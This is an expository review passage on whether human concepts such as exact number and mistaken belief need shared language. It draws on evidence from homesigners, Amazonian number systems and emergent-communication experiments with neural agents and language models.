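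Some studies have found that hearing infants of about 15 months, who can hardly speak, look longer or in a different place when somebody acts on a mistaken belief. Homesigners might show the same sensitivity in a test that measured where they looked instead of asking them to choose. Some psychologists think people have an early system for understanding beliefs that works automatically and a later one that supports deliberate judgements. If they are right, homesigners might have only the early system.

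However, deaf infants with hearing parents already seem to have difficulty with such looking tests at 17 months, so conversations around a child may matter before the child can join in. No one has yet given looking tests to adult homesigners, so the evidence suggests only that they have trouble using the concept of mistaken belief, not that they lack it completely.

### Keeping track of seven

Exact number is a better test case because researchers have studied it in many communities. People and many other animals can distinguish sets of up to about three things and estimate the size of larger ones. The ability to estimate, called the approximate number sense, is part of core knowledge. It depends on ratios, so 5 and 10 are easy to tell apart but 19 and 20 are not. The concept of exactly seven requires something more, because it excludes six and eight.

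A person can match seven objects without having this concept. If somebody lays out a row of seven blocks, the person can put one block next to each. That doesn't work if the seven things are knocks on a table and the person has to wait for the last one before laying out any blocks. The person then has to remember how many knocks there were, and number words are a convenient way to do so.

Spaepen and others gave homesigners both kinds of task, and Quam, Carrigan and colleagues (2025) summarise the results in *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities*. The homesigners were highly accurate, though not perfect, with sets of one to three, but with larger sets they were much less accurate than people who had full access to a language. They live in a country where people count and use money every day, so living among people who have the concept of exact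 number was apparently not enough for them to acquire it.

Some spoken languages have few number words or none. Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, has three words for quantities, which mean roughly "about one", "about two" and "many". *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) describes an early study in which researchers concluded from matching tasks that Pirahã speakers did not represent exact quantities above three. Later researchers objected that the results depended on the kind of task. Speakers of Mundurukú, another Amazonian language, have expressions for numbers up to five but seem to use them approximately. They did well at estimating, but their answers became less exact as the sets got larger.

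Comparisons between peoples can't separate the effect of number words from that of other differences, such as schooling, trade and familiarity with tests. A study of Tsimane' speakers by Pitt and others, also described by da Silva Sinha and colleagues, largely avoids this problem because its participants share a language and a way of life. Tsimane' has regular number words that go well beyond 40, but some speakers know them only up to about 20. These speakers and those who could count higher all did fairly well on simple matching tasks. On harder tasks, each person was limited by how far they could count, and the weaker counters seemed to switch to estimating above their own limit.

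This is the best evidence that number words help people think about exact quantities, though people who count further may also differ in other ways, such as having more schooling. On the simple tasks, people could match sets beyond their counting range, which suggests that the words matter more for remembering and handling exact numbers than for grasping that two sets can match exactly.

The main counter-evidence comes from work by Butterworth and others on Indigenous children in Australia. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues cite this work, which suggests that an understanding of exact number can develop through general mental abilities, with little formal teaching. Quam and colleagues class these children's languages among those without counting systems. A child could match a number of objects without counting, for example by remembering where each one was and putting a new one in each place.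 This would be exact, but it would work only for things that have places, not for sounds such as knocks.

### Twenty number words

Da Silva Sinha and colleagues added a case between the extremes, the Awetý people of central Brazil. According to an earlier description, Awetý had only five or ten number terms, but the researchers found exactly twenty, each a phrase based on fingers and toes. The phrase for ten means the hands are complete, and the phrase for twenty means the feet are complete. All eleven speakers who took the counting test reached 20, and Awetý speakers said they could not count further in their language.

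Twelve Awetý speakers and twelve speakers of Brazilian Portuguese then did the same tasks with numbers up to 20.

| Task | Awetý speakers correct | Portuguese speakers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Match a row of blocks, numbers in ascending order | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Match a row of blocks, random order | 96.3% | 98.3% |
| Match scattered blocks, random order | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Lay out one block per knock, ascending order | 91.7% | 96.8% |
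| Lay out one block per knock, random order | 87.5% | 93.2% |
| Subtract, using pictures of fruit | 96.8% | 99.1% |

The Awetý speakers scored slightly lower on every task, but none of the differences was statistically reliable. The sample was also too small to show that the groups performed equally well. Some of the Awetý speakers had attended local schools, and all spoke at least one other language.

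The study shows that people with twenty number words can handle exact quantities up to twenty. But nobody tested them on 21 or 25, where they would fail if they needed the words, so the study doesn't show that the words are necessary.

### Late words and late numbers

Children learn to recite numbers before they understand them. They first learn what "one" means, then "two" and "three", and only later that counting a set tells them exactly how many things are in it. American children usually understand "one" at two or three, but Tsimane' children at five or six. Boni and colleagues found that Tsimane' children could often recite higher numbers than they could correctly count out in tokens. Schooling was closely related to their progress. Although only 4% of the children spoke Spanish well, 59% counted better in Spanish, probably because they had learned to count at school.

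Deaf children who get access to a language late also take longer to understand counting, whether the language is signed or spoken. Quam and colleagues tested whether the delay extends to sets of two and three, which even infants and many animals can track. Their 153 participants, aged three to seven, watched balls roll into an elephant's head and out through its trunk, then said whether any were stuck inside. The odds of answering correctly on both small-number trials were about 2.6 times as high for children with a language from birth as for those who got one later. Whether the language was English or American Sign Language made no difference.

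The researchers had expected no effect. However, two trials are a crude measure, since a child who guessed would get both right a quarter of the time. The late learners came from poorer families on average, although the analysis allowed for this. Some may also have found the instructions harder to follow. The result suggests that learning language late can weaken even a very basic ability, but not that the ability depends on language.

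### Concept by concept

| Concept | What happens without a shared language or number words |
|---|---|
| What another person sees or prefers | Appears anyway |
| A picture that no longer matches the world | Appears anyway |
| Approximate quantity | Appears anyway |
| Exact sets of one to three | Appears, but may be less reliable when language comes late |
| Counting to find an exact number | Comes later when language or schooling comes late |
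| Mistaken belief | Comes later in many deaf children with late language, and four adult homesigners did not use it in their choices |
| Exact numbers above three | Unreliable in homesigners, and often limited by how far a person can count |

Homesigners have had responsive partners all their lives, so what they lack for the last two concepts seems to be shared words or signs. A learner might therefore be able to acquire these concepts from a record people have made, provided it can learn the language of the record.

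Someone has to create a language's words before others can learn them. The first Nicaraguan signers had no sign language to learn from, and built one by signing with one another. Homesigners also invent signs, but nobody around them uses those signs as a main language, and no community develops them further.

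## Evidence from machines: do agents that talk to each other arrive at human concepts?

Researchers can give artificial agents a partner that learns and uses the same signs, which homesigners lack. They put two or more neural networks into a task that requires communication, provide a set of meaningless symbols, and see what meanings the symbols acquire. If communication alone leads to human concepts, some of the symbols should come to mean things like "dog", "square" or "green".

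### A code that wins every round

Most of these experiments use a referential game, in which a sender sees a target and sends a message that a receiver must use to pick out the target. In *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication*, Brandizzi (2023) traces the game to David Lewis, a philosopher who studied conventions. Suppose the players see two of the eight shapes at a time and have only two symbols, A and B.

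1. A program picks two shapes at random and marks one as the target. The other is the distractor. Only the sender sees the mark.
2. The sender's network gives each symbol a probability, at first about 50%, and draws one. It happens to send A.
3. The receiver sees the same two shapes in random order, along with the symbol, and picks a shape.
4. If it picks the target, both players get a reward of 1. Otherwise both get 0.
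5. After a win, a learning rule adjusts each network so that it becomes more likely to make the same choice in the same situation. In a minimal sender with one adjustable score per symbol and a step size of 0.2, the probability of A would rise from 50% to 55%.

After many rounds, the players might both rank the eight shapes in the same arbitrary order, with the small black triangle first, the large white square second, the small white triangle third, and so on. The sender sends A if the target ranks above the distractor and B if it ranks below. The receiver picks the higher shape after A and the lower one after B, so they win every round. But neither symbol names a group of shapes, because the same shape can get either symbol. The large white square gets A when the distractor is the small white triangle and B when the distractor is the small black triangle.

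Players would win less often if they used human concepts. If A meant "square" and B meant "triangle", they would have to guess whenever both shapes had the same form, and they would win only 79% of the time. There are 28 possible pairs of shapes, and the players can win every round by agreeing, for each pair, which shape gets the A. That allows 2<sup>28</sup> winning codes, about 268 million, and none of them uses the symbols as names for two fixed groups. With more symbols, a human-like code could also win every round, but it would get no more reward than other winning codes.

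### Photographs of 463 kinds of things

*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) was among the first studies in which neural networks played the game with photographs. The pictures showed 463 kinds of things, such as cats, apples and cars, from 20 broader categories. The sender chose one symbol from a set of 10 or 100. After training, the agents won at least 99% of rounds when both saw the same pictures.

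To see what the symbols meant, the researchers sorted the 463 kinds into groups by the symbol the sender used most often for each. They then measured purity, the share of kinds that belong to the most common broad category in their group. A symbol for six mammals and four vehicles would have a purity of 60%. These are the results with 100 available symbols:

| Sender and training | Symbols used | Purity | Points above chance |
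|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose sender | 2 | 19% | 15 |
| Sender designed to compare the pictures feature by feature | 38 | 41% | 23 |
| The same, but the receiver sees different pictures of the same two kinds | 43 | 45% | 21 |
| The same as the second, plus practice in naming pictures | 88 | 70% | 37 |

The general-purpose sender seemed to use its two symbols roughly for living and non-living things. In the third version, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier, so they could not rely on the details of one picture, but the purity hardly changed.

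Human labels made a much bigger difference. The sender in the last row spent half its training learning people's names for 100 kinds of things. When the target was one of these, it chose the right name 47% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. In a follow-up, the sender communicated about pictures that mostly showed things outside those 100 kinds. People who saw its word picked the right picture 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For example, it used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten participants understood.

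### Questions about 64 objects

Human languages have separate words for different properties, which lets people describe things they have never seen. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested whether agents would develop such words. Each object had one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. One agent saw the object, and the other had to find out two of its properties by asking two one-symbol questions. The agents learned to answer perfectly on the 80% of the 64 objects used for training, and the researchers then tested them on the rest.

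| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Does the answerer remember the first round? | Both properties right for new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers together as a code name for the whole object. Two answers allow 4,096 code names, far more than the agents needed, but the agents had no code name for a new object.

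The agents didn't develop a human-like language, although three question symbols and twelve answer symbols seem ideal for one, with one question for each property and one answer for each value. The questioner encoded the whole task in its first question, and an answer symbol could mean one thing in the first round and something else in the second.

The agents developed separate words only under the tightest restrictions. The questioner then used X to ask about colour and Y to ask about shape, and the answer 1 meant "blue" after X and "triangle" after Y. The answerer had no memory of which round it was in, so its answer to a given question had to mean the same thing in both rounds.

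People also have limited memories, so a similar restriction may have shaped human languages. But an engineer can limit an agent's memory without giving it a partner. Kottur's agents also received colour, shape and style as separate inputs, so they didn't have to discover these properties. Even with these inputs and a cooperative partner, they didn't use human-like words until the researchers had removed the alternatives.

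### Agents that could talk about noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated the photograph game with 100 different random starts. For every pair of pictures, they calculated how similar each agent's representations of the two were, then correlated these similarities with the other agent's and with those in the original input. The input came from a network that had learned to recognise human categories, so the agents started with a great deal of information about human concepts.

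In the successful runs, the sender's and receiver's similarities correlated at 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input. The agents came to agree with each other by moving away from the human categories. For instance, the similarity between two pictures of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 for the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

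The researchers then replaced the photographs with random noise. Agents that had trained on identical pictures still won 95% of rounds, and those that had trained on different pictures of the same kinds won 87%. In more than 99% of the noise pairs, the sender's preferred symbol changed when the other item became the target. Much like the players who ranked the eight shapes, the agents were apparently comparing the two items rather than naming what they saw.

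Agreement between networks doesn't by itself show that both have found the structure of the world, because networks that train together can agree almost perfectly on something that has little to do with that structure. The networks behind the Platonic hypothesis trained separately, so joint training can't explain their agreement.

### Describing groups

People often talk about whole kinds of things, as when a parent warns a child to avoid all lions. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, therefore had agents describe groups of objects. In a world of coloured shapes, a teacher saw ten targets that fitted a concept, such as "red triangle" or "blue or rectangular", and ten distractors that did not. The teacher could send up to five symbols to a student, which had to use them to decide which objects were targets. In a second world, the objects were photographs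 of birds, grouped by species.

The researchers compared three games. They also measured how closely the messages matched the concepts, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

| What the teacher described | Shapes: accuracy on new concepts | Shapes: match | Birds: accuracy on new concepts | Birds: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 98% | 0.04 | 89% | 0.05 |
| A group, with the same examples for both agents | 87% | 0.59 | 78% | 0.17 |
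| A group, with different examples for each agent | 75% | 0.66 | 73% | 0.26 |

The agents did worse in the harder games, but their language was much more consistent. When teacher and student saw different examples, the teacher usually described red triangles with the same five symbols, whereas its messages for them varied widely when it described single objects. Larger groups also led to more systematic messages.

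Agents that had described only single shapes were close to chance when they had to describe groups. Agents that had learned to describe groups could also pick out single shapes with 83% to 91% accuracy, but their languages were still inconsistent. One teacher's message for "yellow triangle" combined symbols from "yellow" and "triangle", but its message for "green triangle" contained no symbols from "triangle".

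Varied tasks thus give agents a reason to name groups, but people chose the groups. The researchers defined them with human words for colours and shapes or took them from a list of bird species, and the teacher saw which objects belonged. If the game had rewarded agents for picking out "matching" shapes (large and black, or small and white), they might well have developed a name for that group.

### Colour words

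Colour is a better test because nobody has to tell the agents where one category ends and the next begins. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) used 330 colour chips from the World Color Survey, which recorded the colour words of 110 languages. The sender saw one chip and sent one of 1,024 words, enough to give every chip its own name. The receiver then had to choose between that chip and a different one.

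Human colour words strike a balance between two goals. A language with one word for all colours is simple but useless, and one with 330 words is precise but hard to learn. Researchers measure a system's complexity by how many bits of information its words carry about the colour the speaker has in mind. Four words that don't overlap and are equally common carry 2 bits, and a separate word for every chip would carry 8.4. Accuracy is the information a listener gets from the words about the actual colour. The best possible systems minimise

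*I*(*M*; *W*) − β · *I*(*U*; *W*),

where the first term is complexity, the second contains accuracy, and β sets how much accuracy counts. *M* stands for the speaker's meaning, *W* for the word and *U* for the colour. Earlier research had shown that human languages come close to the best accuracy possible for their complexity.

The networks' systems from 60 successful games were also all near the limit, and their complexity was between 0.84 and 2.8 bits, almost exactly the human range. The networks even won slightly less often than they could have, but with simpler systems. At one level of difficulty, the best pair won 98.8% of rounds with a complexity of 2.7 bits, while the simplest flawless system the researchers found had a complexity of 3.75 bits.

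It was crucial that the networks had to send separate words. When the researchers let messages vary more smoothly during training, the systems became more complex and eventually inefficient. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour categories are a general property of communication with discrete signals and don't depend on human biology. In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020) also found near-optimal systems in a different game, in which the receiver got only the word and had to work out the colour.

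But a colour naming system can be efficient without resembling a human one. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated 800 artificial systems by placing typical colours at random and grouping similar shades around them. About 38% of these were clearly unlike the system of any language in the survey, but were more efficient than the human systems.

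All these agents also started with something like human colour vision. They received each colour as three numbers from a colour space in which distances approximate the differences people see. Such features affect which categories are easy to learn, as they did for the learner that perceived "matching" instead of colour, and agents given a bee's colour vision would have had a different space to divide into categories.

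Agents may not need a partner to develop colour categories. According to *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, these categories can develop in a network that only learns to recognise objects, though such networks usually learn from labels that people provide.

### New learners

Human languages have to pass from one generation to the next, and Carlsson and colleagues added this step. In each generation of their experiment:

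1. A new speaker learns colour words from 300 examples that the previous speaker produced. Some colours are always missing, so it has to generalise.
2. A new listener learns from the new speaker.
3. The two play the game together, and both adjust their use of the words.
4. The speaker names another 300 colours for the next generation.

They ran this for up to 250 generations, and also tried each half of the process on its own.

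| What the agents did | Resulting colour systems |
|---|---|
| Learned from the previous generation but didn't play | Often too simple, with a single word for all colours in about 6% of runs |
| Played together for one generation | Often more complex than human systems |
| Both | Within the human range of complexity and more like human systems than the random ones |

When the process started from systems that were efficient but unlike human ones, their average distance from the nearest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, below the 0.29 at which Carlsson and colleagues began to count a system as unlike any human one. Learning favours simple systems and playing favours informative ones, so it makes sense that the combination worked best. But Carlsson and colleagues don't know which details of the process matter. In Chaabouni's game, a single pair of agents stayed within the human range without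 any new learners, so the result also depends on the game.

In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, Tucker and colleagues built the same balance into training by rewarding agents for winning and for sending informative, simple messages. Carlsson and colleagues report that this also led to human-like colour systems.

### More partners, and drift away from people

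Two agents that only talk to each other can rely on conventions that only they share, so adding partners should make their language less idiosyncratic. A 2020 survey, Lazaridou and Baroni's *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describes an experiment in which adding a third agent was enough to make two agents with different codes adopt a common one.

The code that agents share may still differ from the human one. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, first trained a speaker and its listeners on English colour words that people had used in a similar game. The agents then played without people. Drift is the average distance between the agents' typical colour for a word and the human one, on a scale where black and white are 100 apart. Compactness measures how fully each category fills the region it spans, and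 is 0.32 for the human words.

| Stage | Rounds won | Drift | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning from people's words | 87% | 10 | 0.60 |
| After playing with one listener | 94% | 40 | 0.24 |
| After playing with 5 listeners | 93% | 42 | 0.28 |
| After playing with 30 listeners | 92% | 49 | 0.31 |

Playing made the agents better at communicating with each other but also moved their words away from the human meanings. More listeners made the categories tidier but increased this drift. More practice with human data reduced it. When the researchers repeated the examples of rare words often enough in the first stage, the drift after playing fell to about 27 or 28, however many listeners there were.

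Some human habits may depend on having a human body. In every human language, common words tend to be short. Lazaridou and Baroni describe networks that gave the longest messages to the most common things, because long messages are easier to tell apart and talking takes a network no effort. This supports Bennett's argument that partners need similar compulsions to understand each other, at least by giving a reason why partners with different compulsions would develop different languages.

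### A community as a single learner

The AI researcher Tadahiro Taniguchi has proposed a theory of how communication could produce shared concepts without rewards for winning a game. His hypothesis of collective predictive coding, which *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) develops, treats language as the result of a community's joint attempt to explain what its members perceive. The usual model is the Metropolis–Hastings naming game, named after a standard method of statistical sampling:

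1. Two agents attend to the same object, and each forms its own inner representation *z* of it.
2. The speaker proposes a sign *w*\* that fits its own representation.
3. The listener compares this with the sign *w* it has been using. It accepts the new sign with probability min(1, *P*(*z* | *w*\*) / *P*(*z* | *w*)), where *z* is its own representation.
4. The listener updates its categories, and the agents swap roles.

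Suppose the listener has been calling an object "bim" and the speaker proposes "bam". If what the listener perceives has a probability of 0.2 under "bim" and 0.1 under "bam", the listener accepts the new name half the time. If the probability under "bam" is 0.4 instead, the listener always accepts it.

Neither agent has access to the other's representation, but after enough rounds the signs follow the distribution that a single mind would calculate from both agents' observations. *System 0/1/2/3* (2025) extends the idea to a whole society, which collectively estimates the signs *w* and all the private representations *z*<sup>*k*</sup> from everyone's observations *o*<sup>*k*</sup>. *On Parallelism in Music and Language* (2025) suggests that musical meaning might arise in a similar way from emotional states. *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model* (2026)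 adds the control of bodily states, so that agents can develop shared concepts of emotion.

In this theory, joint attention ensures that both agents mean the same object, which the comparison in step 3 requires. The theory also implies that a solitary learner with enough sensors could learn the same concepts as a community, because the community learns what one mind with all its observations would. Communication saves the learner from having to observe everything itself, which supports the practical claim about social priors but not the claim that they are needed in principle. The signs still depend on how the agents perceive things, so a community that perceived "matching" would probably have a word for it.

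### Conventions among language models

Language models have already learned human concepts from text, so experiments with them instead test whether machines can agree on a convention. Ashery and colleagues (2025) had models play a naming game in which two agents at a time each choose a word. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five rounds. No agent gets a reward for agreement across the group, as *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) explains of a similar game.

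Whole populations of models settled on one word anyway. They also developed collective preferences that the models did not show individually, according to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026). In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model that reached agreement did so 2 to 28 times faster than simple rule-following agents, which typically need 2,076 interactions. In one run, after all 24 agents had agreed on a word, six began to insist on a different one, and the whole group switched to it within 162 interactions.

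Some of these agreements may not be conventions, because no other word could realistically have won. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes work by Flint and colleagues with four models and eleven pairs of words. The winning word became more predictable as the population grew. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

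Even a small bias can have this effect in a large group. If each agent independently prefers one word with a probability of 55%, a majority will prefer that word in about 84% of groups of 101 agents and 99.9% of groups of 1,001. The models' shared bias determines the outcome in these large populations before the agents communicate, whereas the herders' history determined who got the north pasture.

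Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raise a different objection in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. The naming game is well known, so the models may be reproducing material about it from their training data. Either way, the agents add a shared label to concepts they already have. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) compares LLM agents with the classic version of the game, in which agents start with no words. Even there, the agents only have to agree on a name for an object that is already given.

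### Self-play in Diplomacy

Private conventions cause problems when machines have to work with people. AlphaZero could learn chess from self-play because a sound move works whatever the opponent is used to. But in Diplomacy, where seven players move armies on a map of Europe, nobody can get far without support from others. In the "no-press" version, players can't exchange messages, so they have to infer one another's intentions from the moves.

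Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy without any human data. In a two-player version of the game, where cooperation has no value, DORA played better than the best humans. In the full game, its way of playing was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. Bakhtin and colleagues took this as the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has several stable ways of playing, each of which works only among players who share it.

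In 2022 they gave an agent a prior taken from people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes a method that first trains a network to imitate human players and then penalises the agent for departing from it. At its core, the agent chooses an action *a* with a probability proportional to

τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ),

where τ(*a*) is the probability that the imitated human would choose it, *Q*(*a*) is its expected reward, and λ sets how strongly the human prior counts.

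Suppose a human player would support an ally 90% of the time and make a strange move 10% of the time, and the agent expects a reward of 0.5 from supporting and 0.6 from the strange move. With λ = 0.1, the agent still supports the ally 77% of the time. With λ = 0.02, it does so only 6% of the time. The human prior therefore mostly determines the choice when the expected rewards are close, but a large enough difference in reward can override it, as evidence can override a prior in Bayes' rule.

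Two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, played 200 games in a tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both had a higher average score than every human who played more than two games. The human data mattered even though the agent exchanged no messages and played against no people during training.

### Cooking with strangers

In a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks must put onions in a pot, fetch plates and deliver soup without getting in each other's way. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found that agents trained by self-play did very well with each other but much worse with a program that imitated human players. Agents trained with such a program did better. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. Lazaridou and Baroni attribute the problem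 to the peculiar conventions that agents develop together, and they expect similar trouble when machines with invented languages have to talk to people.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) found a way round this. They trained many pairs of agents by self-play from different random starts and saved copies at several stages, from beginners to experts. They then trained a new agent to cook with all of them. When paired with people, it scored higher than both agents trained by ordinary self-play and agents trained with an imitation of human players. People also strongly preferred it as a partner.

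This is the best evidence that an agent can learn to work with people without any human input beyond the game itself. The agent's partners had such different habits and abilities that it could not rely on any one convention and had to adapt to each partner in the kitchen. It learned entirely from other machines to expect a partner with unfamiliar habits, which is a social prior.

Practice with varied partners probably worked in the kitchen game because the game leaves few arbitrary choices open. Two cooks in a circular kitchen have to agree on whether to walk clockwise or anticlockwise, which is one bit of information, and an agent can see the answer after a few steps. A player who joined a game with the 268 million winning codes would need up to 28 bits to identify the code in use, one for each pair of shapes. Practice with varied partners can teach an agent to look for a convention, but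 not which convention people use. The more there is to agree on, the more the agent has to learn from people or their records.

### Human partners or any partners

On this evidence, communication alone gives agents a shared code and, in the colour games, an efficient one. Whether the code contains human concepts depends mainly on what people contribute. Lazaridou's sender reached a purity of 70% when it also practised with human labels, compared with 41% when it played with the same kind of partner but without the labels. Zhang's agents began with human colour words and drifted away from them as soon as they talked only to each other.

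Colour is the main exception, since networks without any human words developed human-like categories. But these networks had human-like colour vision and used discrete messages, so they faced the same problem as people and had the same relevant features. Similar networks may also develop human-like versions of other concepts that depend mostly on perception. They are much less likely to do so for promises or ownership, which none of these games contained.

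The human contribution could also come from records, as it did with the labels in the photograph game and the human games used to train Diplodocus. No person corrected any of the agents in these games during training, so the experiments don't show whether a human partner would have taught them more than the same amount of recorded human behaviour.

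## What follows for building agents that share human concepts

Developers who want an agent to share human concepts don't have to settle the dispute between the schools first, because they can draw on several sources at once. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, describe three routes to AI systems that act in the physical world. A system can learn from stored human data, from acting on its surroundings without people, or from acting together with people. They consider the last route largely unexplored. For a developer interested in social priors, the choice comes down to four designs:

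| Design | What it supplies | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in social priors | A head start in noticing partners and their cues | Designers have to work out which priors matter | The agent detects a cue but can't use it in new situations |
| Train among artificial partners | Unlimited practice in adapting to others | Skilled partners and varied worlds to practise in | Private conventions, and copying of bad behaviour |
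| Train with human partners | Answers in terms of the concepts people use now | People's time, patience and privacy | People stop answering, or the agent asks only easy questions |
| Train on records, then interact | Many human concepts before the first conversation | Huge amounts of human data | Fluent speech hides remaining differences |

### Cues that an agent sees but cannot use

Some social priors, such as a sense of where others are looking or pointing, seem easy to build into an agent. Experiments in *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) suggest that this sense does little on its own.

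In small grid worlds modelled on psychologists' experiments with children, the agent has to get an apple, usually with the help of a second character that follows a script. The agent doesn't have to learn to recognise eyes or arms, because it receives the direction of the other character's gaze and pointing as numbers.

In the pointing task, the room contained two objects of the same kind, and the character pointed at the one that gave access to the apple. The agent trained on this task with boxes, switches, levers and two other kinds of object, and separately practised opening a single door with nobody else around. When it was then tested with two doors, it succeeded in only 45.2% of rounds, no better than guessing, compared with 95.2% for the familiar objects. Since the agent could already open doors, it had apparently learned a separate rule for each kind of object rather than a general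 concept of what pointing is for.

The same kind of agent had trouble with other social skills:

| Skill | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Using spoken hints | The character names the right object's colour or says how close the agent is | Worked with familiar objects, failed with a new one |
| Joint attention | Hints are reliable after eye contact and random otherwise | The agent didn't separate the two well enough to succeed |
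| Imitation | Watch the character use an unfamiliar object, then use it | Failed |
| Knowing what another sees | Eat the apple only when the character isn't looking | Partly succeeded |
| Swapping roles | Take over the partner's half of a joint task | Playing the other half first gave no advantage |

The last task copies an experiment in which children, but not apes, learned their partner's role faster if they had already played their own. One agent first practised receiving a marble from a partner, while another practised the same move alone. The agent that had practised alone then learned the partner's role slightly faster, and Kovač and colleagues think this is because the other agent had got used to waiting.

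Changing the partner's behaviour helped more. In the hardest version of one task, the agent had to make eye contact and say "Help, please" before it got any hints. Agents trained only on this version failed, but those that started with a mixture of versions, some without these requirements, later mastered it. They learned fastest when the mixture also included rounds in which the partner fetched the apple for them.

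Built-in social behaviour may also improve the teaching a learner receives. *Why Robots Should Be Social* describes a robot that learned the meanings of words from human teachers, who were sensitive to its social cues. A robot that looks at the object it is unsure about might therefore get a more useful answer.

### What an agent needs before it can copy

Standard reinforcement learning often doesn't lead an agent to copy skilled partners, even when it could. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed novices and experts on a grid with three identical goal tiles. Each agent had to visit the tiles repeatedly in a hidden order. An agent always earned 1 point for its first tile. After that, it earned 1 point for each correct tile and lost 1.5 for each wrong one. Agents turned from red to blue as they collected rewards, so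 a novice could see who was doing well.

Only two orders are possible, so a novice that guesses its second tile is right half the time and loses a quarter of a point on average. One mistake would reveal the order for the rest of the round, but novices that trained alone all learned to stop after the first tile. Novices that used a standard training method among experts did the same.

The reason lies in how such an agent learns. After each round, the method changes the agent's connections θ in proportion to

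Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>) · *R*<sub>*t*</sub>,

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *R* is the reward it collects afterwards. Suppose a novice watches an expert pick up a key and open a door, but earns nothing itself. Every *R* is then zero, so the whole sum is zero, and the novice learns nothing from what it saw.

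Ndousse and colleagues therefore made the novices also predict what they would see next. An expert's unexpected move caused a prediction error, and to reduce the error the novice had to learn how experts behave. Most of these novices eventually scored higher than the experts. They waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, then followed the expert once it had found the order. When the experts were less skilled, only one novice in five outscored them.

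The novices had learned how to use an expert, not just a particular set of moves. In a maze and other new worlds with new experts, they did much better than agents trained to imitate the original experts directly.

Predicting the next view is not a social prior, because it involves no assumption that other agents exist. The child in Bengio's account learned from her father's words in much the same way, by predicting them. However, the designers also built a world in which agents did better by following others. Agents did not learn to rely on experts when there was no penalty for wrong tiles.

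One novice that always trained alongside experts could at first solve the task alone, but after about 500,000 rounds it came to depend on them and did much worse without them. The researchers then changed its training so that it was alone in three rounds out of four. It kept its ability to solve the task both with experts and alone, and it did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

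### Remembering after the expert has left

An agent that follows a guide but forgets the route when the guide leaves has learned little. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained agents to remember the route. They turned the tile game into a three-dimensional world with hills, obstacles and at least four coloured spheres. The guide was a program that was given the correct order of the spheres, which was hidden from the agents. Agents earned rewards for following that order or its reverse. With five spheres, an order picked at random would be right one time in twelve.

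To measure how much an agent got from the expert, they compared its scores when the expert stayed for the whole round (*A*<sub>full</sub>), left halfway through (*A*<sub>half</sub>) or never appeared (*A*<sub>solo</sub>). If *E* is the expert's own score, the measure is

½ · (*A*<sub>full</sub> − *A*<sub>solo</sub>)/*E* + ½ · (*A*<sub>half</sub> − *A*<sub>solo</sub>)/*E*.

An agent that follows the expert perfectly but forgets immediately scores ½ + ¼ = 0.75. One that also remembers scores 1, and one that ignores the expert scores 0.

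The researchers then removed parts of the training to see which ones mattered:

| What they removed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The expert | The agent learned to avoid the spheres and scored nothing |
| The agent's memory | It scored nothing |
| The task of predicting where the expert was | It treated the expert as background noise and scored nothing |
| The expert's absences during training | It followed the expert but couldn't continue alone |
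| The gradual increase in difficulty | It did much worse in complicated worlds |

The prediction task in this experiment is a social prior, since it built in the assumption that the expert's position was worth knowing. The agent needed the task only during training. Bhoopchand and colleagues suspect that a simpler world or a more powerful learning method might make it unnecessary.

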